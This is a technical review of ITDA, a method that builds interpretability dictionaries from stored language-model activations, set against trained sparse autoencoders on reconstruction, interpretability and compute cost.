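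These results may also explain an apparent disagreement in recent research. O'Neill and colleagues found that better inference improves the codes. According to Vafaii and colleagues, Barin-Pacela and colleagues (2026) replaced an autoencoder's encoder with an iterative search on the same learned atoms, found that this did not close the gap in recovering features, and concluded that learning the dictionary was the bottleneck. Both findings make sense if O'Neill and colleagues started from a good dictionary, as they did when they supplied the true one, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues started from a poor one.

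The evidence from language models is less clear. Vafaii and colleagues call the results of iterative inference on them mixed, citing work by Chanin and by Sun and colleagues. Nobody knows the true atoms of a language model, so it is hard to tell which rows of the table above resemble its dictionaries.

The TopK rows also show that a dictionary can reconstruct moderately well with the wrong atoms. With 12,288 true atoms, the learned atoms had an average similarity of only 0.18 to the true ones but still explained about 40% of the variance. A dictionary of stored activations could therefore reconstruct a fair amount even if none of its atoms corresponded to a single feature.

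### Why stored activations make weaker atoms

A stored activation combines everything the network represented for one token. Suppose a network represents four features along four perpendicular directions, and each activation contains two of the features at strength 1, so there are six possible activations. A trained dictionary containing the four directions could reconstruct each of the six exactly with two atoms.

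Now suppose the dictionary contains these four activations instead, before scaling:

(1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, 1)

No weighted sum of the stored activations can reconstruct (1, 0, 1, 0) exactly. In each stored activation, the first and third coordinates have the same total as the second and fourth, so the same is true of any weighted sum. The closest possible reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which leaves half of the original vector's squared length unexplained.

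With a low enough threshold, ITDA would add (1, 0, 1, 0) as a fifth atom. The sixth activation, (0, 1, 0, 1), could then be coded exactly as (1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 1) − (1, 0, 1, 0), but this takes three atoms and a negative coefficient. The stored dictionary has more atoms and longer codes than the trained one. Real networks represent far more features, which should increase the number of combinations that the dictionary lacks. But real features tend to occur in familiar combinations, which makes a stored activation more likely to be useful again.

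Training also helps when activations are nearly identical. Take (1.6, 1.2) and (2, 1) from the construction example, and suppose one atom has to represent both. Storing the first leaves a total squared error of 0.16, and storing the second leaves 0.128. The best possible atom, about (0.856, 0.517), points between the two activations and reduces the total to 0.072. Gradient descent on the squared error would find this atom, even though it reconstructs neither activation perfectly.

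K-SVD, a 2006 algorithm by Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein, can find that atom without gradient descent. It alternates between computing a sparse code for every data point by pursuit and replacing each atom with the direction that best fits what the other atoms leave unexplained in the data points that use it. In the two-activation case, one atom update gives (0.856, 0.517).

DB-KSVD, a 2025 method, applies the same idea to neural network activations. It falls between storing activations unchanged and training an autoencoder, since it learns its atoms from data but without gradient descent. As a result, its atoms lack the labels that ITDA atoms have.

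There is also some evidence that learned atoms matter less than one might expect. In 2011, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng found that dictionaries of randomly sampled image patches worked nearly as well as learned ones, as long as the encoder was good. But they judged the dictionaries by how well their features worked for image classification, which does not require accurate reconstruction. ITDA does require it, because the language model continues its computation from the reconstructed activation. Small image patches are also simpler than activations, which combine information from a whole passage of text.

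### Training the atoms for the search

If both the atoms and the search matter, one can train the atoms with the search in place. MP-SAE, an autoencoder by Costa and colleagues, does this by running matching pursuit inside the network during training. The atoms adapt to the way matching pursuit will use them, but learning them by gradient descent takes more computation than constructing an ITDA dictionary.

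Choi and colleagues take a similar approach with Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning, or ConSDL. Each training step has four parts.

1. Compute a non-negative code for each activation with FISTA, keeping the dictionary fixed.
2. Refit the coefficients of the chosen atoms without the sparsity penalty, which reverses the shrinkage that the penalty caused.
3. For each atom in a code, find the most similar other atom in the same code, and add a penalty if their cosine similarity exceeds a set limit.
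4. Update the atoms by gradient descent to reduce the reconstruction error and the similarity penalty, keeping the codes fixed.

The refit serves the same purpose as the least-squares step in OMP. The similarity penalty stabilizes training, because without it several atoms can drift towards the same direction. The penalty applies only to atoms that appear together in a code, so two atoms that never occur together may still have similar directions.

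The researchers tested ConSDL on the artificial data described above, adding versions in which some atoms appeared much more often than others, for a total of 16 settings. ConSDL recovered the true atoms and coefficients almost perfectly in all of them, including those where existing autoencoders did badly. An encoder's errors therefore seem to harm the dictionary as well as the codes, because training uses the inaccurate codes to update the atoms, and the worse atoms then lead to worse codes.

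On activations from two vision models and two language models, ConSDL produced more consistent results across separate training runs than the average of six autoencoder designs, including TopK and MP-SAE. Agreement improved by 17.6% between dictionaries and by 35.9% between coefficients. These numbers measure consistency, not reconstruction accuracy. In the artificial data, though, methods with more consistent dictionaries also recovered the true atoms better, with a correlation of 0.90.

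A similar check for ITDA would build several dictionaries from the same activations in different orders and measure how much they have in common.

Vafaii and colleagues developed BeFOND, another method without an encoder. It computes each code by repeated updates in which overlapping atoms compete to explain the activation. Its dictionary learning rule also tries to compensate for the slow progress that rare features make in ordinary training. On Gemma 2 2B, a BeFOND dictionary with about 524,000 atoms, trained on roughly 6 million tokens, detected named concepts as well as existing autoencoders of the same width trained on 8 billion.

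That is only five times as many tokens as ITDA used. The result concerns concept detection, so it does not show that BeFOND would reconstruct as well after so little data. But it suggests that standard autoencoders need so much data partly because of how they learn, and that storing activations is not the only way to avoid this.

### The missing control

Leask and colleagues report no reconstruction score for a dictionary of randomly sampled activations, so it is unclear from their test whether ITDA's threshold rule chooses good atoms or whether any equally large set of activations would reconstruct as well.

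As a baseline, Smith's experiment included a randomly chosen dictionary of the same size as the autoencoder's, which performed very poorly under pursuit. But he doesn't describe it as made of activations. Random directions are a much weaker baseline than sampled activations, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others and a sample of them would reflect this.

Random sampling might score better than the threshold rule. The threshold rule's likely advantage is better coverage of rare cases, which would contribute little to the CE loss score because the score averages over all tokens.

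The control would need very little new code. ITDA's construction algorithm already allows a random sample as the starting dictionary, and with a high enough threshold the algorithm would never add to that sample. The comparison would have to use the same dictionary size, L0 and decoding algorithm for both dictionaries, and test them on texts that neither was built from. It should also repeat the random sampling several times to measure how much the score varies by chance.

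Decoding a trained dictionary with matching pursuit too would show how much of the gap comes from each source. The difference between the random sample and the ITDA would show how much the threshold rule helps, and the difference between the ITDA and the trained dictionary would show how much is lost by not learning the atoms. Comparing the trained dictionary's results under matching pursuit with those under its own encoder would show how much the search contributes.

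## Are the atoms and codes interpretable?

Some of ITDA's atoms are clearly active on one kind of text, but the published evidence consists of three hand-picked atoms and some benchmark scores that are hard to interpret. Whole codes are harder to understand than single atoms, because each code is a sum of up to 40 stored activations, each of which also reflects the context it came from.

The inputs on which an atom is active may have nothing in common, and even if they do, the atom's label may not describe them. A code can also make little sense as a whole when each of its atoms is easy to interpret.

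### Three atoms from Llama 3.1 70B

Leask and colleagues built their dictionary of 17,939 atoms from activations at layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, halfway through the model. They decoded 1.28 million tokens from the Pile and looked at what the tokens with the largest coefficients on an atom had in common, which is how researchers usually interpret an autoencoder's atoms. They did not run SAEBench on this model because collecting the activations would have cost too much. Instead, they describe three atoms that they say they cherry-picked.

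| Atom | Label | What the tokens with large coefficients share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "How", from a headline about a television series | The word "How" |
| 16990 | "surprising", from a blog comment | Surprise and amazement |
| 17002 | "a", from an advertisement for homework help | Offers of help, especially to students |

The label fits atom 50 well. The atom's coefficient is above 4 on questions that begin "Q: How", about 2 when "How" opens a later sentence, and 0.767 on a sentence with a lower-case "how" in the middle. The atom therefore seems to represent the word "how" together with its position at the start of a text.

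Atom 16990 has its largest listed coefficient, 5.482, on a sentence about how astounding it is that goats can climb. Other high values come from a heading with the phrase "surprising reasons" and a complaint about an "unbelievable" file problem. But the sentence about goats begins "It astounds me", another begins "It's great that", and the atom's own source has "It 's surprising". The atom may partly represent this way of passing judgement, but five examples above 2 are too few to tell.

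The label of atom 17002 is misleading. The atom is active on offers of help, which the surrounding passage suggests but the word "a" does not. Leask and colleagues point out that a reader cannot immediately tell from the label whether the token or its context matters. The token may matter a little too, since one of the five examples above 2 is a software comment about libraries "that a) do not change frequently".

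Two of the other four examples come from the advertisement that produced the atom, and one of the five examples for atom 16990 comes from that atom's source passage. The sample therefore overlaps with the texts used to build the dictionary. Because the tables show random examples from bands of coefficients, the source passages may account for a fair share of the strongest responses. Excluding each atom's source document would better show how the atom behaves on new text.

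Three examples are too few to show how often labels are reliable. One could measure this by giving a language model only an atom's label and source passage and asking it to predict where the atom is active, but the ITDA paper doesn't report such a test.

### Small and negative coefficients

The tables mainly show what an atom's large coefficients mean, but most coefficients are small. With 40 picks per token, the search would pick the average atom for up to about 2,850 of the 1.28 million tokens. Many of these picks have little to do with the atom's apparent meaning. The surprise atom, for example, has a coefficient of 0.923 on a software licence and 0.519 on the header of a web page. Leask and colleagues say that small positive coefficients are also hard to interpret in sparse autoencoders.

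Large negative coefficients make up about seven in a million of the total. The cut-off is probably −2, where the appendix divides its examples. If the total means the roughly 51 million picks in the sample, there would be about 380 of them. They seem unevenly spread across atoms. The table for atom 50 has five examples below −2, while the lowest values for the other two atoms are −1.081 and −0.822.

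The five examples for atom 50 suggest a reason. Most seem to come from the first word of a text, such as "Most", "Check" or "Plus". Atom 50 also comes from the start of a text, so it probably contains a component that all opening words share. If the search first picks other atoms that contain too much of this component, it can correct the excess by subtracting some of atom 50.

### Decomposing a camera patent

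The appendix of the ITDA paper decomposes three activations with an L0 of 40. One is the activation at the token "on" in a patent for a camera system that exchanges data with a camera "by obtaining information on" something. The table below shows the seven largest of the 23 listed coefficients.

| Coefficient | Text that produced the atom |
|---|---|
| 4.22 | Electronic imaging of financial documents such as cheques |
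| 2.76 | A composite member formed in an insulator |
| 2.53 | A touch-screen terminal scanning several frequencies |
| 2.19 | The composite member again |
| 2.02 | Gathering information during a pregnancy about how painful labour might be |
| 1.58 | Something that fits the body of its wearer |
| 1.37 | The touch-screen terminal again |

All of these except the pregnancy text look like patents. Ten of the 23 listed atoms look like patents, and they account for about 59% of the sum of the listed coefficients. The code therefore identifies the type of document well but the subject less precisely, because none of the listed snippets mentions a camera and the closest is about electronic imaging.

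The search probably picked the sentence about pregnancy, which otherwise looks like an error, for its grammar. It contains the words "information on", and several atoms with smaller coefficients have similar phrases, including "update on" and "ideas about". But the code consists only of atoms and coefficients, so a reader has to guess this by comparing the two texts. It is harder to guess why the code includes a text about how people's gait changes with age (1.19), or a Portuguese question about saving a login name (1.16).

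The other two published decompositions follow a similar pattern. One is for the token "question" on a website for psychology studies. The two largest coefficients belong to atoms from "Questions or Need Help" and "Recent questions have been raised", and the smallest listed coefficient, 0.49, belongs to an atom from text that mentions a professor of psychology.

In the other example, the token is "clinical", in a report on repairing an aneurysm in a kidney artery. The largest coefficient, 5.07, belongs to an atom from the phrase "two clinical cases" in a text about blade implants. Atoms related to the subject have smaller coefficients, 1.78 for coronary artery disease and 0.85 for kidney cysts. Unrelated atoms also appear, with coefficients of 1.30 for a Python programming question and 0.82 for a hearty baked meal.

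Large coefficients thus tend to capture the token and document type, while smaller ones mix relevant details with unrelated text. This differs slightly from the autoencoder that Costa and colleagues trained with matching pursuit, which they say picks atoms for coarse structure first and then adds finer details.

### Why stored activations bring their context along

Matching pursuit cannot use one part of a stored activation without adding everything else the network represented for that token, which makes the codes less accurate and harder to interpret.

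Suppose an activation has three coordinates, one for the phrase "information on", one for patents and one for pregnancy. The activation from the camera patent is x = (1, 2, 0). The dictionary has a patent atom, (0, 1, 0), and an atom from the pregnancy text, (0.8, 0, 0.6).

Matching pursuit first picks the patent atom with a coefficient of 2, leaving (1, 0, 0), and then the pregnancy atom with a coefficient of 0.8. The reconstruction is (0.64, 2, 0.48), with a squared error of 0.36. It contains some pregnancy, although x contains none.

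If the dictionary also had an atom for pregnancy alone, (0, 0, 1), the search would pick it next with a coefficient of −0.48, and the squared error would fall to about 0.13. The reconstruction would be better, but the code would be more confusing because it would include two atoms about pregnancy for a text that doesn't mention it.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) makes the general point that a wrong sparse code leads to a wrong interpretation, however accurate the reconstruction. Atoms that stand for named concepts by construction, such as the J-lens directions discussed earlier, avoid such mixtures but reconstruct much less of each activation.

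### Automated interpretability and sparse probing

Leask and colleagues also ran SAEBench tests on dictionaries for Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B. In the automated interpretability test, the language model that described an atom makes its predictions on new sequences, some that activate the atom at various strengths and some chosen at random. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score for M sequences as

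score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷ_m = y_m]

where y_m is 1 if the atom is active on sequence m and 0 otherwise, ŷ_m is the prediction, and the bracket counts 1 when they agree. If the model classifies 12 of 15 sequences correctly, the atom scores 0.8.

Sparse probing tests whether a few atoms are enough to detect a known concept, such as positive sentiment. It compares each atom's average coefficient on texts with and without the concept, selects the k atoms whose averages differ most, and trains a linear classifier on their coefficients. Leask and colleagues used k = 1, 2 and 5, and all the atoms. High accuracy with k = 1 means a single atom matches the concept closely.

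The paper plots ITDA's automated interpretability scores and summarises them in two ways. The introduction calls them "comparable" to those of sparse autoencoders. The discussion says that ITDA does worse on interpretability tasks than recent designs such as TopK and p-annealing autoencoders, but often does about as well as ReLU autoencoders.

Both statements can be true, since "comparable" could refer to the ReLU autoencoders. But according to the appendix, a ReLU autoencoder was generally the worst of the trained ones, and the best was TopK or p-annealing. Matching the weakest baseline is a much more modest result than the introduction suggests. Small differences between the methods may also be noise, since Chanin found that the scores vary a lot between runs.

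Leask and colleagues advise "strong caution" with all these results. They used a beta version of SAEBench, whose tests were designed for autoencoders. They say sparse probing scores are not directly comparable because ITDA has negative coefficients and atoms of length one. For example, if an atom's coefficient is 2 on half the texts with a concept and −2 on the other half, its average over those texts is zero. The test could then miss the atom even if its coefficient is always zero on texts without the concept. They also cite evidence that autoencoders detect concepts less well than other methods.

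They consider automated interpretability more transferable, but doubt that it measures interpretability well. ITDA may be at a disadvantage on this measure too. Its search normally makes 40 picks for every token, so an atom can count as active even when the search only used it for a small correction.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes intervention scoring, which tests whether the effects of changing an atom's coefficient are interpretable. This could help distinguish corrections from meaningful atoms.

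### Random networks can score well too

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high interpretability score shows that an autoencoder has found something the language model learned. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a further control, they replaced the trained model's token embeddings with new random noise each time a token appeared.

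Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 atoms sampled from each autoencoder. It then used each description to judge whether the atom was active on marked tokens in a set of texts. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance.

The overlap was smaller in the smallest models, including Pythia-70m, where the random versions scored noticeably lower. The problem may therefore be less serious for the two small Pythia models in the ITDA comparison than for larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B.

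A random transformer can produce interpretable atoms because a word still has the same embedding every time it appears. An atom that is active only on the word "How" is easy to describe, so it would score well whether or not the network had learned anything. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each atom's activity is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

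where p_t is the share of the atom's total activity that falls on token t. With base-2 logarithms, an atom that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers. In the random ones, it tended to stay low.

Measuring this entropy would be useful for ITDA. Atom 50 would have low entropy and atom 17002 higher entropy, so atom 17002 is better evidence that a dictionary can capture something learned, even though its label is worse. Building an ITDA on a randomly initialised model would give a baseline for both the entropy and the interpretability score.

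### Do the atoms that matter most score worse?

An average score treats all atoms equally, but a few may account for most of a typical code. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines an atom's dominance on an input as its share of the sum of absolute coefficients. In the camera patent, for example, the atom about electronic imaging has a dominance of about 14% among the listed coefficients.

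They also replaced the usual test with a harder one. A language model is given an atom's description and three texts on which the atom's activation is low, medium and high, and has to rank the texts by activation. Random guessing would be right one time in six. Testing only whether an atom is active can miss a second meaning. If an atom is active on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles, a random sample of texts may contain neither, because both are rare. A description that mentions only Socrates would then appear perfect.

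The ordering test covered more than 600 autoencoders. On average, the most dominant quarter of atoms scored 61.8%, and the rest scored 64.1%. The difference is small, but it appeared in 65% of the autoencoders, and anyone who uses codes to explain a model would want the dominant atoms to score higher. It was not significant for two of the seven designs, Gated and JumpReLU.

The dominant atoms were also more likely to have near-duplicates. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160m, one atom was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", but their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its output.

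Zhang and Wang did not test ITDA, which already has near-duplicate atoms, such as the neighbouring ones from the insulator patent. Their ordering test seems well suited to ITDA because, unlike a test of whether an atom is active, it distinguishes a coefficient of 4 from one of 0.1.

### Searching stored activations with a language model

*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) presents HARP, a method that searches a collection of stored activations for each new question instead of building a fixed dictionary. The collection holds 26 million Gemma 2 9B activations from about 3,900 documents and includes the text around each activation's token. A language model then investigates a new activation without seeing the text it came from.

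1. Search the database for the stored activations most similar to the new one.
2. Read their texts and identify a common theme, such as music.
3. Average the activations that fit the theme to get a direction for it.
4. Remove that direction from the new activation and search again with what remains.

HARP resembles orthogonal matching pursuit, since its removal step fits all the chosen directions by least squares and keeps the remainder. But its directions are averages over several texts, so incidental context partly cancels. If "information on" appears in texts about pregnancy, tax and football, their average keeps the shared phrase and reduces each topic to a third of its strength.

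HARP also subtracts the mean from every activation before storing it, and removes the directions of greatest variance from each search query. Without these steps, the searches returned generic neighbours instead of texts with related content. The published ITDA algorithm does neither, which may be one reason some of its atoms seem unrelated to the text.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In the first two rows of the table, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

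| Test | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Telling it apart from closely related text | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Guessing a secret word the model was trained to hide | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Guessing the gender the model assumes the user has | 94% | 91% | 72% |

A language model judged that HARP also covered more of the main themes in 200 summaries of legislation and 200 Wikipedia passages, by a factor of 1.9 over the autoencoder and 1.6 over the oracle. The stored collection initially had few legal texts, and HARP did well on the legislation only after the researchers added more. They present this as an advantage of a training-free method, but they also adjusted HARP's data to suit the test and left the other methods unchanged.

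The two concept-detection results provide little evidence about searching stored activations, because HARP's language model got them by writing 25 sentences designed to differ only in the concept and taking a difference of means. The secret-word test used a single search of the database, so it is better evidence that retrieval works.

The autoencoder scored 0.704 on concepts taken from automatically written descriptions of its own atoms, with each concept tested using the atom it described. This should have been easy if the descriptions were accurate. The low score suggests that labels written by language models can also be unreliable, so ITDA's labels should not be compared with a perfect alternative.

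HARP's results show that stored activations contain enough information to identify concepts, if a method can compare many texts and ignore what they don't share. They don't show that ITDA's codes are interpretable, because HARP does not reconstruct activations or produce a fixed sparse code. HARP is also slower than decoding with a dictionary, since each question takes several calls to a language model.

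### Comparing atoms with human annotations

Checking atoms against labels that people have already made also avoids relying on a language model's descriptions. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used photographs of birds labeled with features such as "striped belly" and photographs of everyday scenes labeled with the objects in them.

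They use a form of matching pursuit to match atoms to concepts rather than to decode activations. Suppose a concept is present in images 1 to 4. Atom A is active on images 1 and 2, and atom B on images 3, 4 and 5. The search picks A first because it has the higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It then removes images 1 and 2 and picks B to cover the concept's remaining images. Together the atoms are active on images 1 to 5, which raises the F1 score from 0.67 to 0.89. This would suit a dictionary of stored activations, where several near-duplicate atoms might share one concept.

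The researchers then edited images to change one feature at a time, for example by making a plain breast spotted, and measured whether the matched atoms switched on or off as expected. This score fell to nearly zero for an autoencoder with random weights, and the matching score also fell clearly. Two existing measures of whether atoms have a single meaning distinguished trained autoencoders from random ones much less consistently.

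This doesn't contradict the results for random transformers, because Klotz and colleagues randomised the autoencoder and left the image model unchanged, while Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained autoencoders on it.

Klotz and colleagues compared only autoencoders, but one of their findings may matter for ITDA. With TopK autoencoders on the bird images, the match with human annotations improved up to 2,048 atoms, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that dictionary size also affects interpretability in ITDA. If the same decline happens with stored activations, the much larger dictionaries they suggest could give better reconstructions but less meaningful atoms.

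## How much computation does it save?

In the only direct timing that Leask and colleagues report, building an ITDA dictionary was 15 to 60 times faster than training an autoencoder. Most of the saving comes from using about 1% as many activations. However, decoding with matching pursuit is slower than running an encoder, so decoding a lot of text can cancel the saving.

ITDA takes less computation than a sparse autoencoder to collect activations from the language model and build the dictionary. It takes more to decode new activations, and this decoding continues for as long as someone uses the dictionary.

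### The published figures

Leask and colleagues write that ITDAs train 100 times faster than autoencoders and need around 1% of the tokens. The share depends on how many tokens the autoencoder is trained on. ITDA's 1.2 million tokens are 1% of 120 million, 0.4% of 300 million, and 0.08% of the 1.5 billion that Chanin used to train his larger autoencoders.

On GPT-2 small, each ITDA took 8 minutes on average, while each autoencoder took two to eight hours on comparable hardware, depending on its size. ITDA was therefore 15 to 60 times faster, and the claimed factor of 100 is closer to the ratio of tokens used than to the ratio of measured times. The comparison also ignores differences in reconstruction quality. A fairer test would measure how long each method needs to reach the same CE loss score.

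The largest autoencoder had 128 times as many atoms as the smallest (98,304 versus 768) but took only about four times as long to train. Much of the two-hour minimum therefore probably had nothing to do with dictionary size. It likely came from running GPT-2 and moving its activations around, and ITDA avoids most of this work by reading far less text.

Leask and colleagues also built dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on a consumer GPU, from 1 million activations. The language models themselves are much too large for that GPU, so they collected the activations with NNsight and NDIF, research tools that give access to the internals of large models. At two bytes per number, a million activations from the 70B model take up about 16 GB, which easily fits on a laptop. Storing 300 million would take about 4.9 TB.

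### The cost of decoding one activation

An encoder computes one dot product per atom, which takes about m·d multiplications for m atoms of d numbers each. Plain matching pursuit computes the dot product of every atom with the current pursuit residual at each step, so L0 steps take about L0·m·d multiplications. Subtracting the chosen atom adds a negligible d multiplications per step.

The Llama 3.1 70B dictionary has 17,939 atoms of 8,192 numbers each. An encoder of that size would need about 0.15 billion multiplications per token, while matching pursuit with 40 steps needs 5.9 billion. A consumer GPU was still enough, because a card that performs 10 trillion multiplications a second could decode the million activations in about ten minutes.

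Choi and colleagues timed several methods on activations from Pythia-160m, using one Nvidia H100 GPU. The table gives microseconds per token, excluding the time to run Pythia. The last column is their own search, which runs 30 steps of FISTA and five steps of refitting.

| Atoms | L0 | TopK encoder | Matching pursuit | FISTA and refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 32 | 0.12 | 2.38 | 2.28 |
| 6,144 | 64 | 0.21 | 8.38 | 4.26 |
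| 12,288 | 128 | 0.37 | 31.06 | 8.22 |

Matching pursuit was 20 times slower than the encoder in the smallest setting and 84 times slower in the largest. The computation it needs grows with the number of atoms and L0, while FISTA takes a fixed number of steps. At an L0 of 128, FISTA was almost four times faster than matching pursuit.

The operation counts show a larger gap than the times. In the largest setting, matching pursuit took 256 times as many operations as the encoder, twice the 128 that the formula gives. The extra factor of two probably arises because the implementation rebuilds the whole reconstruction at each step instead of subtracting one atom. Much of the TopK encoder's time goes to finding the largest coefficients. A ReLU encoder with the same number of operations took only 0.14 microseconds.

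### Storing the atoms' products

Most of the work in plain matching pursuit is unnecessary. When the search subtracts c times atom k from the residual, the dot product with any other atom j changes by a known amount:

new product with j = old product with j − c·(d_k · d_j)

If a table holds the dot product of every pair of atoms, each step needs only m multiplications instead of m·d. In the earlier example with x = (2, 1), the first dot products were 2, 2.2 and 1, and the search picked d2 with a coefficient of 2.2. The dot products of d2 with the three atoms are 0.8, 1 and 0.6. Subtracting 2.2 times these from the first dot products gives 0.24, 0 and −0.32, the same values the search got by recomputing the dot products from the residual.

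The total falls to m·d multiplications for the initial dot products plus L0·m for the updates. For the Llama dictionary, this is about 0.148 billion, less than 1% more than an encoder needs. Fetching a different table row for each token is slower on a GPU than one large matrix multiplication, so the saving in time would probably be smaller than the saving in multiplications.

The table holds m² numbers for m atoms. At four bytes per number, it takes 1.3 GB for 17,939 atoms, but about 69 GB for 131,072 atoms, which would nearly fill an H100 with 80 GB of memory. Computing the table for the Llama dictionary takes only about as many multiplications as decoding 450 tokens by plain matching pursuit.

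The shortcut would also speed up construction. Each new atom adds a row to the table, but the first step of the search has already computed the dot products between the activation that becomes the new atom and all the existing atoms. Dividing them by the activation's length gives the new row. Only the products between new atoms from the same batch still have to be computed. Leask and colleagues' published matching pursuit listing does not use a table and recomputes every dot product at every step.

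### When the saving runs out

The example below compares the two methods at equal width, using plain matching pursuit with an L0 of 40. It assumes that the autoencoder trains on 300 million tokens and needs 4·m·d multiplications per token, with m·d each for the code, the reconstruction, the gradient of the encoder weights and the gradient of the decoder weights. It leaves out the language model's computation.

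| | Autoencoder | ITDA |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used for building | 300 million | 1.2 million |
| Multiplications per token | 4·m·d | 40·m·d |
| Total for building | 1,200 million·m·d | 48 million·m·d |
| Decoding one token later | m·d | 40·m·d |

Building the ITDA takes 25 times less computation than training the autoencoder, a saving of 1,152 million·m·d. Decoding each token then takes 39·m·d more computation than with the autoencoder, which cancels the saving after about 30 million tokens.

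Leask and colleagues decoded 1.28 million tokens to interpret their Llama atoms, about 4% of this limit. Larger studies could easily exceed it. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) set aside a billion tokens of text to evaluate autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

The saving depends on how each step is implemented. The operation counts of Choi and colleagues imply 6·m·d multiplications per training token instead of 4·m·d, which would raise the saving to about 37 times. Their matching pursuit also uses twice as many operations as in the formula, which would bring the saving back down to about 19 times.

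Their measured times lead to a similar estimate. Training a TopK autoencoder with 12,288 atoms took 1.05 microseconds per token, or about five minutes for 300 million tokens. If the time for matching pursuit is proportional to L0, a search with 40 steps would take about 9.7 microseconds per token, or 12 seconds for 1.2 million tokens. That is about 27 times faster, but the two methods would take equally long if matching pursuit ran on about 33 million tokens. ITDA should be slightly faster than these estimates because its dictionary is smaller than m for most of the construction.

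A table of stored products would nearly remove this limit. Decoding would then take only 40·m more multiplications per token than an encoder, and for activations with 8,192 numbers the method would save computation overall for more than 200 billion tokens.

### The cost of running the language model

Five minutes is far less than the hours that researchers report for training an autoencoder, because it excludes the time spent running the language model. Chanin trained autoencoders on 200 million artificial activations in 20 to 30 minutes each, while training on 300 million activations from a language model took about three hours. He attributes the gap to not having to run a language model for the artificial data, although those autoencoders also had small dictionaries of 4,096 atoms.

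Collecting activations from a small model takes little compute. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports collecting 210,000 activations from Pythia-70m in about 40 seconds on one A100, the GPU generation before the H100. At that rate, ITDA's 1.2 million activations would take about four minutes and 300 million would take about 16 hours. Longer runs are probably faster per token, because loading the model takes up part of the 40 seconds.

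For a large model, most of the computation goes to collecting activations. A transformer needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so reaching layer 40 of 80 in Llama 3.1 70B takes about 35 billion. With 17,939 atoms, training an autoencoder adds about 0.6 billion per token and plain matching pursuit adds 5.9 billion. For the token counts in the illustration, ITDA would take about 217 times less computation overall than the autoencoder, close to the 250-fold difference in token counts.

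The extra computation for decoding also matters less when someone has to run half of Llama to get each activation, because plain matching pursuit then adds only about 17% to the computation. The break-even point of 30 million tokens therefore matters mainly for small models, or for stored activations that people decode repeatedly.

Even when a dictionary takes little compute to build, the rest of a project can take a lot, which is why there are no SAEBench results for the Llama dictionaries. In Chanin's study, training took about 84 H100-hours and the evaluations took 500 to 650, although he evaluated many intermediate versions of each autoencoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a total of 1,000 to 1,200 hours on the newer H200. Most of that time went to storing activations for sparse probing and training transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but predict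 an MLP block's output from its input.

### What autoencoders cost to train now

The comparison by Leask and colleagues dates from early 2025. In more recent work, the amount of computation used for training varies widely. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) gives training times in hours on a single A100 for three language models. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) describes training much wider autoencoders, with 64 times as many atoms as the activation has dimensions. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, written by chanind-goodfire for the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the time per training step on one H100. The Goodfire rows below are those step times multiplied by the number of steps in a run of 500 million tokens.

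| Source | Autoencoder | GPU time for one |
|---|---|---|
| *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* | GPT-2 Large | 2.1 A100-hours |
| *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* | Gemma 2 2B | 8.2 A100-hours |
| Chanin | 300 million tokens | about 3 H100-hours |
| Chanin | 1.5 billion tokens | about 12 H100-hours |
| chanind-goodfire | Gemma 2 2B, 262,144 atoms | 4.3 to 6.1 H100-hours |
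| chanind-goodfire | Gemma 2 2B, 1,048,576 atoms | about 28 H100-hours |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | Qwen3-1.7B, 64 atoms per dimension | 116 A100-hours |

The lower Goodfire figure for 262,144 atoms comes from storing numbers in fewer bits, which made each step 1.41 times as fast and used 45% of the memory. It also made it possible to train a million atoms on one GPU. That run lasted only 200 steps, to show that it worked, so the million-atom figure is a projection.

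Training an autoencoder for a small model therefore still takes a few hours, and training a very wide one can take more than a hundred. ITDA is still faster to build by these figures, but two other findings may narrow its advantage.

Researchers can train many autoencoders on the same activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports training 30 autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, each with about 500 million tokens, in 17 hours on two GPUs. That is just over one GPU-hour per autoencoder, which would be hard to achieve without sharing the activations.

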